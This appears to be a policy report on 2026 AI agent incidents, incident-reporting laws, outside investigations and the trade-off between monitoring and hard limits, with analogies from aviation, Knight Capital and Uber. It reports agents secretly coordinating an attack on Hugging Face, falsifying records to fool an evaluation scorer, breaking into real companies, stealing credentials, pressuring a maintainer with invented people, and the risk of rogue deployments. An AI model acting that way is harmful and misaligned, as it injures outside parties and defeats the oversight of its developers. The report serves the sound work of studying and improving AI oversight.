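The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its determination. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a third law with the same definition.

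In the EU, Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The systems' providers must notify national authorities of these incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The AI Act's duty to report, in Article 73, seems to be in force but to apply to hardly any systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed many of its duties. The amended *Article 113* sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and Article 73 isn't among the exceptions. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

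The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers models rather than their uses. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

The American reports contain very little. A developer in California or New York must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Both states exempt these reports from public-records requests. At most, the public will get a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law requires a developer to tell the organisation its model attacked, although data-breach laws may.

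### Which of the 2026 incidents would the laws have covered?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category that could have applied was the one for deception.

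In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether that category applied, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. On 26 August, two weeks after Snow spoke, the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, reported that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had made part of the record show something other than what happened. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer, not people. Still, the argument that the agents deceived their developer is stronger than it was at the hearing.

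The harder condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone could argue that hundreds of agents secretly cooperating to attack another company demonstrate this, but the law gives no way to measure such an increase. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must report an incident only once it knows how serious the incident is, when the report is supposed to help people find that out.

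The next table applies the definitions to the year's other incidents. Apart from California's view of the Hugging Face breach, the table's entries are interpretations, and a regulator might disagree.

| Incident | California and New York definition | EU Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | No, in California's view | No | Probably |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Probably not | No | Possibly |
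| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No | No | Probably not |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | Probably not | No | Possibly |

Article 73 covers none of them because agents in a hacking evaluation aren't high-risk systems under the Act. The AISI case also shows how narrow the American deception category is. It covers only deception of the model's developer, and the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer was deceiving the maintainer.

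The code of practice comes closest to requiring a report of the Hugging Face attack, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. But the AI Act's duties concern models that a company has put on the EU market. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and about 5% on the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. The duty to report the attack might therefore depend on that 5%, which would be strange.

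A duty to report wouldn't have made OpenAI's announcement come sooner. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. Each deadline runs only from when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to cover unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and failures of safety or security, even when nobody has been harmed. If a full report would interfere with the response, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. A spokesperson for California's emergency office replied to similar criticism that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The worry about volume is fair, but the law could cover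 serious incidents like those disclosed this summer, none of which it made reportable, without covering every incident. OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI apparently had no duty even to report the breach, so it could decide whether outsiders examined the breach and on what terms. On 29 July it agreed with METR and Redwood Research on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the evaluation itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much of its own or others' systems the agents had compromised, and how well the company had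 investigated. It also limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May.

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which they already had. To test whether they were still missing anything important, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

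This is a good check, and other investigators could copy it, because it doesn't depend on the company's assurance that it has handed everything over. But these investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model that ran most of the agents.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, and AI agents did most of the reading. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which people could only spot-check. The investigators caught several errors late and expect others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

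A model from another company could also have read the transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process them. Cost is another obstacle, because few outside investigators could pay for the access to OpenAI's models that METR used, which was worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave METR this access for free, and METR took no payment from the company.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

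Critics object mainly to the scope of the work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures, or about what the company knew and when.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable, and that OpenAI answered their questions openly and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

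The investigators' account of what the agents did deserves a good deal of trust. It is detailed, describes its own weaknesses, and includes findings unflattering to OpenAI. But nobody independent has published a check of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or why they let the runs continue, so information on those questions still comes mostly from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation that may look into them.

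### A regular assessment of four companies

METR had already tried having evaluators come on a schedule instead of after a disaster. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four that used only the non-public facts the companies had approved.

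In the assessment, METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite monitoring and other safeguards). It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, so the companies couldn't count on their monitoring and security to prevent one. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down, but it expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

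Hundreds of the July agents spent days on a project that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so METR was right to be concerned about unseen activity. The agents weren't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy. Still, any company could have left the project before approving the use of its information, without readers ever knowing. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator can't learn from the report which company monitors its agents worst.

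METR says the pilot wasn't designed to hold the companies robustly to account. But unlike the July investigation, the pilot examined monitoring before anyone knew of a major failure, when there was still time to improve it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation deals with near misses and accidents separately. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

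NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system but can't use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

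Reporting aviation safety problems to NASA works because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, pilots gain something by reporting, and there are enough airlines to make a report hard to trace. AI companies have no comparable system. SB 53 mostly requires reports of actual harm, not near misses, and it doesn't bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. A report that isolated agents had built a message board on a package server might have narrowed the source to three or four companies, and people in the industry could probably have guessed which one. An AI version would have to share the lesson in more general terms, such as "check whether agents can leave each other messages through shared software". That advice would have been quite useful to other developers in June.

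The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency independent of the regulator, investigates aviation accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and some serious incidents. The Board can demand records and testimony, and the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to its investigations, but the Board decides the scope and writes the findings. Nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have one less reason to withhold information.

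Wijk and colleagues had similar expertise but none of these powers. OpenAI chose the dates, provided the evidence and could withdraw its cooperation. A public AI investigator would need the authority to preserve and obtain transcripts, agreed rules on what developers record, and enough money to analyse millions of pages without asking the company under investigation for free computing power.

The aviation model fits AI less well on speed. The Board usually takes one to two years to finish an investigation, and by then a developer may have replaced the AI model several times. Wijk and colleagues published within a month. An AI board could issue early findings while it kept investigating, as the aviation board does when it finds an urgent hazard.

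### Can employees speak to outside evaluators?

Pilots who report to NASA worry mainly about their licences. AI researchers don't need a licence, but they can lose their jobs.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals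 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can legitimately forbid staff to pass on certain secrets, even to an evaluator it works with. But evaluators depend on staff who speak freely. Wijk and colleagues talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers that summer. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, people who think a badly judged message could get them fired will probably say less next time.

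California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients. Other whistleblower laws may protect employees who talk to evaluators, but employees would want to know that before speaking. A simple improvement would be for each agreement with an evaluator to state in writing which staff may talk to the evaluator, about what, and through which channels.

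### Proposals to make outside assessment mandatory

Illinois went further than California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The audits start in 2028. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a summary and a redacted report.

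The company still hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. The auditor mainly checks whether the company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. In June 2026 an auditor might have had no objection to OpenAI's handling of the message board, because a message board among isolated agents doesn't clearly meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk nationwide, with stricter duties for larger developers. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI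 supports the bill.

A September draft of a Senate bill would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

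The main dispute is over state laws. The Senate draft would override them, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards instead of rules that vary by state. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies and might reach developers that no state covers well. But if Congress replaced the Illinois audits with a weaker requirement, outsiders could get less access than they're due to get in 2028. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further (ARI, 2026).

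What auditors are allowed to do will matter as much as whether audits are mandatory. An auditor who can choose which transcripts to read, talk to the on-call staff and publish unwelcome findings could have looked into the 27 June alert, while one who only receives a folder of documents from the company would probably never have heard of it.

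## When is seeing not enough to prevent harm?

An auditor usually arrives after the harm. But even someone watching as it happens may be unable to prevent it, for four reasons.

The system may act faster than people can respond. In 2012 a faulty trading program lost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, more than $460 million while its staff were still looking for the fault.

Seeing an action after it happens may not prevent harm if the action can't be undone. Fortune (2026) reports that a security company's malware scanner was among the systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package from the public registry couldn't undo the exposure of the credentials.

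The observer may not understand what she sees. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed.

The observer may also lack the power or the incentive to act. In March 2018 a manager at Uber warned executives by email that the company's self-driving test cars were having too many collisions and that their drivers were poorly trained, the news site The Information later reported. Five days later one of the cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The manager couldn't stop the tests, and the people who could were trying to get a driverless taxi service ready.

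These problems need different remedies. A better display might have helped at Three Mile Island, but it wouldn't have given the Uber manager the authority to halt a test.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. After the failure, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause back nine years.

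Knight's automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

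In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router and reused a software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails about some early orders. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

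When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router didn't receive that information.

Senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

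Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. Knight merged with another trading firm within a year of the incident, and it also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

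| Link | What held | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The emails named the router and the old function; the screen showed the positions growing | The screen ran late and omitted the limits |
| Understanding | Staff saw that something was badly wrong | They couldn't find the source, and one repair made it worse |
| Warning message | The emails went out 89 minutes before trading | Nobody treated them as warnings |
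| Power to act | Staff could change the software on every server | They had no guidance on when to disconnect it |

The SEC thinks Knight could have prevented the loss by building the emails into its monitoring. But somebody would still have had to work out from the words "Power Peg disabled" that one server was about to trade without limit. After the market opened, the lack of guidance mattered more. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, and a rule to disconnect it first could have saved most of the money.

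An automatic limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. If the router had stopped there and the loss had been proportional, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

Knight had also had a smaller warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data when the market opened. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

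### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying Three Mile Island. He called a system tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast, and in such a fixed order, that people have no time to correct a mistake. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer loses an exam paper, the student can resit the exam next month and little else changes. Perrow argued that when a system is tightly coupled and its parts also interact in ways people don't expect, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

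Each order from Knight's router led to a binding trade within moments. The fault arose from an abandoned function, a moved counter, a reused switch and a missed server, each of which would probably have been harmless alone.

Perrow is less convincing when he treats such accidents as inevitable. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the new code could have averted this one. But firms can't double-check everything, and his more useful advice is to loosen the coupling between a system's parts. A position limit does this by keeping one mistaken order from being followed by a million more. He also warned that every added safety device makes a system more complicated and can cause new accidents.

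### What information changes

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), media and technology researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a general case against relying on transparency and list ten of its limits. People may see inside a system without understanding it. A company may bury the important facts among many others, or disclose them too late to matter. Above all, disclosure changes little if the people who receive it have no power over those it exposes.

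Knight's 97 emails support the point that people must understand what they see, and the Uber manager's warning supports the point that they need the power to act on it. But these points can be overstated. When OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in July 2026, Anthropic voluntarily searched its own records and found break-ins it had not known about. The disclosure worked because it reached people who had the transcripts, the authority to stop their evaluations and a reason to worry.

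Ananny and Crawford also wrote mainly about what the public can learn about algorithms. Inside a company, the person who reads a log is more likely to know somebody who can act on it. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to publishing information in the hope that someone will use it than to giving it to a named person with a duty to respond.

### The driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automatic system failed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the driver had been looking at her phone.

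The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, in part because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the driver got an audible warning only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

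Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs damage to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame in a way that protects the system and the company behind it. Her main historical examples were Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

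The legal outcome in Tempe fits her account well. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea better explains why only the driver faced charges than why Herzberg died. The driver had a working brake, and the investigators thought she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. So she had some control, and her distraction was a cause of the crash. But the investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about their tendency to stop paying attention. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

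### Should policy rely on a human overseer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use at all.

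The research on human attention gives Green's first claim considerable support, although the overseers in those experiments caught some of the planted problems. His second claim is harder to test, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. Knight is a private-sector parallel. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual statement required by the SEC's rule on market access. The statement said that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the SEC pointed out that this is different from saying that its controls worked. Staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they ran as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

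Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that tests support any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. A company could apply the same rule to an AI agent by testing whether its staff can stop the agent in time.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) require an overseer to have knowledge of the relevant facts, the power to act, self-control and fitting intentions, so information meets only one of four conditions. The four conditions help distinguish failures that look alike from outside. Knight's staff had good intentions and could change the software, but they didn't understand what was happening. Uber's driver could have seen the danger and braked, but she wasn't watching the road.

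Sterz and colleagues describe the conditions that would make human oversight work, and Green doubts that most institutions will meet them, so the two disagree less than they seem to. If an organisation can't meet one of the conditions, perhaps because the system is too fast for anyone to understand in time, then Sterz and colleagues' account also gives it a reason not to rely on a person.

### Limits that work when nobody notices

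Some measures restrict the damage even if everyone is asleep.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Somebody has to work out what each task needs | Staff widen them to avoid interruptions |
| Delay before irreversible steps | Urgent work waits | Nobody checks during the delay |
| Reversible actions | Extra storage, including data people wanted erased | The problem comes to light after the recovery period |
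| Spending and rate limits | Large legitimate jobs slow down | Many agents each stay under the limit |
| Market circuit breakers | People who need to sell can't | Traders rush to sell before the halt |
| Automatic shutdown | False stops and lost work | Staff switch it off, or stopping is dangerous |

Narrow permissions limit an agent to what its task requires. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them can't empty the company's account, even if it misreads its instructions. These limits fail if the agent finds other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They also don't prevent harm within the task. An agent that tidies a customer database has to be able to delete records, so it could delete the wrong ones.

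A delay still depends partly on people. If a company holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, any harm comes ten minutes later, but each email still goes out unless a person or a program cancels it. Delays therefore work best for rare and important steps, because somebody will check them.

Making an action reversible gives people much longer to catch a mistake and undo it. If the retailer's agent had moved customers' records to a recycle bin for 30 days, missing the seven o'clock backup would hardly have mattered. But for those 30 days the retailer would also have kept the records of customers who had asked it to delete them. And 30 days would have been far too short for Anthropic, which found its January break-in at least six months later.

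Rate limits are often easy to add. The retailer's agent had removed 3,200 records by half past two. A limit of 100 an hour would have held it to 150, but a legitimate job of the same size would then have taken 32 hours. A limit on network connections could work similarly. According to Fortune, one of Anthropic's internal research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company. If that company was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, a model capped at 100 targets would have had about a 1% chance of reaching it.

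A cap on each agent doesn't limit the group. Sixty purchasing agents that may each spend €4,000 can spend €240,000 together. Groups can also be much larger, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Knight made the same mistake with people. Some of its trading groups had limits, but no automatic limit covered the whole firm.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to limit the effects of panic. In the United States, trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These rules halted the market four times in March 2020. China introduced a stricter version in January 2016, which paused trading at 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them, and on the fourth day trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended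 the system that night.

A circuit breaker also responds only to what it measures. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the market as a whole didn't crash, so a breaker that measured the whole market wouldn't have stopped the orders.

Automatic shutdown goes wrong most easily when people find it annoying. The car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the others. Sometimes stopping isn't enough. The reactors running at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically after the earthquake of March 2011, but their fuel still needed cooling, and it melted after the tsunami cut off the power.

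One clear advantage of fixed limits, such as spending caps, over human approval is that they don't depend on a person resisting persuasion. In the British tests, Liu and Gold reported for CNN, a software maintainer withstood an agent's "social engineering", but someone less firm might have given in.

### Anthropic cuts off the internet

In October 2026 Anthropic removed internet access from all its internal evaluations rather than rely on monitoring them. It had already done this for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. The company extended the restriction after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each agency. Access would stay off until the company had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour, according to Europa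 Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

In its August guidance for outside organisations that test its unreleased models, Anthropic made isolation the default but allowed some evaluations to use the internet, provided that monitors could reliably detect and halt a run that exceeded its scope. By October it was no longer willing to rely on such monitoring for its own evaluations, even though it rated the harm so far as minimal. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

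The suspension means Anthropic learns less. Mythos 5 attacked real companies after treating the evidence that they were real as part of a simulation. If every system in an evaluation is simulated, a model that assumes so is correct, and researchers can't find out directly what it would do on the live internet. The suspension doesn't affect customers' agents, which still use the live internet every day.

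Anthropic's experience also shows how the measure can fail, since its earlier break-ins happened in environments that were supposed to have no internet connection. A company that relies on isolation has to keep checking it, so Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and to report if it succeeds.

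The same guidance asks testers to confirm that a task is possible. In many of the October cases, Claude had received ambiguous or impossible tasks, and Anthropic says that models often respond to an impossible task with strategies nobody intended. Removing such tasks takes some preparation, but it leaves less unintended behavior for the sandbox to contain and for the people watching it to catch.

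### Detection first, or limits first?

People who prioritize better detection argue that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Agents are useful because they can handle unexpected situations, and tight restrictions make them much less useful. Detection can also reveal a broken limit that a company may otherwise trust for months. After July, both OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in monitors that can trigger a pause or block an action (Fortune, 2026), so detection is increasingly tied to an automatic response.

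The other side wants AI systems to have limits, and people to have the authority to stop them, before anyone relies on a monitor. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about an attacker, and argued that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. On this view, detection comes too late if the harm takes a minute, and achieves little if the person who receives the alert can't stop anything.

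One way to compare the two positions is to ask, for each incident, whether knowing about it promptly would have been enough to prevent the harm, and whether a limit would have worked.

| Incident | Would prompt knowledge have been enough? | Would a limit have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No; staff saw the positions grow | Yes, if a firm-wide cap had stopped the router |
| Uber crash | Only if the driver had been watching the road | Probably; emergency braking |
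| Hugging Face breach | Doubtful; staff had seen related behaviour in May and June | Only if the isolation had held |
| Mythos 5's package | Probably; hours passed between the plan and the upload | Yes, a sandbox that was really closed |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Only with a check before the model sent the form | Yes, no internet access |

Limits do better in this comparison, but the comparison is biased towards them. With hindsight it's easy to name the restriction that would have prevented a particular accident, and the table leaves out the useful work the same restriction would have blocked at other times. The table also includes two incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the malicious package, in which a company already had a limit and it failed.

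A trial would be better evidence for detection if it tested both the monitor and the people who respond to it, day and night, and they stopped most harmful runs in time while rarely stopping harmless ones. Evidence for limits would be a complete record of what they blocked, showing that little of it was useful work, and a count of the harms they failed to block. If most of those harms came from actions the agent had permission to take, that would favour detection instead.

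Until such evidence exists, whether limits or monitoring should come first depends on the action. A mistaken code change can wait for a reviewer, but for a payment, a public message or an attack on someone else's server, the limit should come first, because if monitoring fails there, nobody gets a second chance to prevent the harm. If Anthropic publishes the test results that lead it to end its suspension of internet access, they could help settle how good detection has to be before it can replace a limit.
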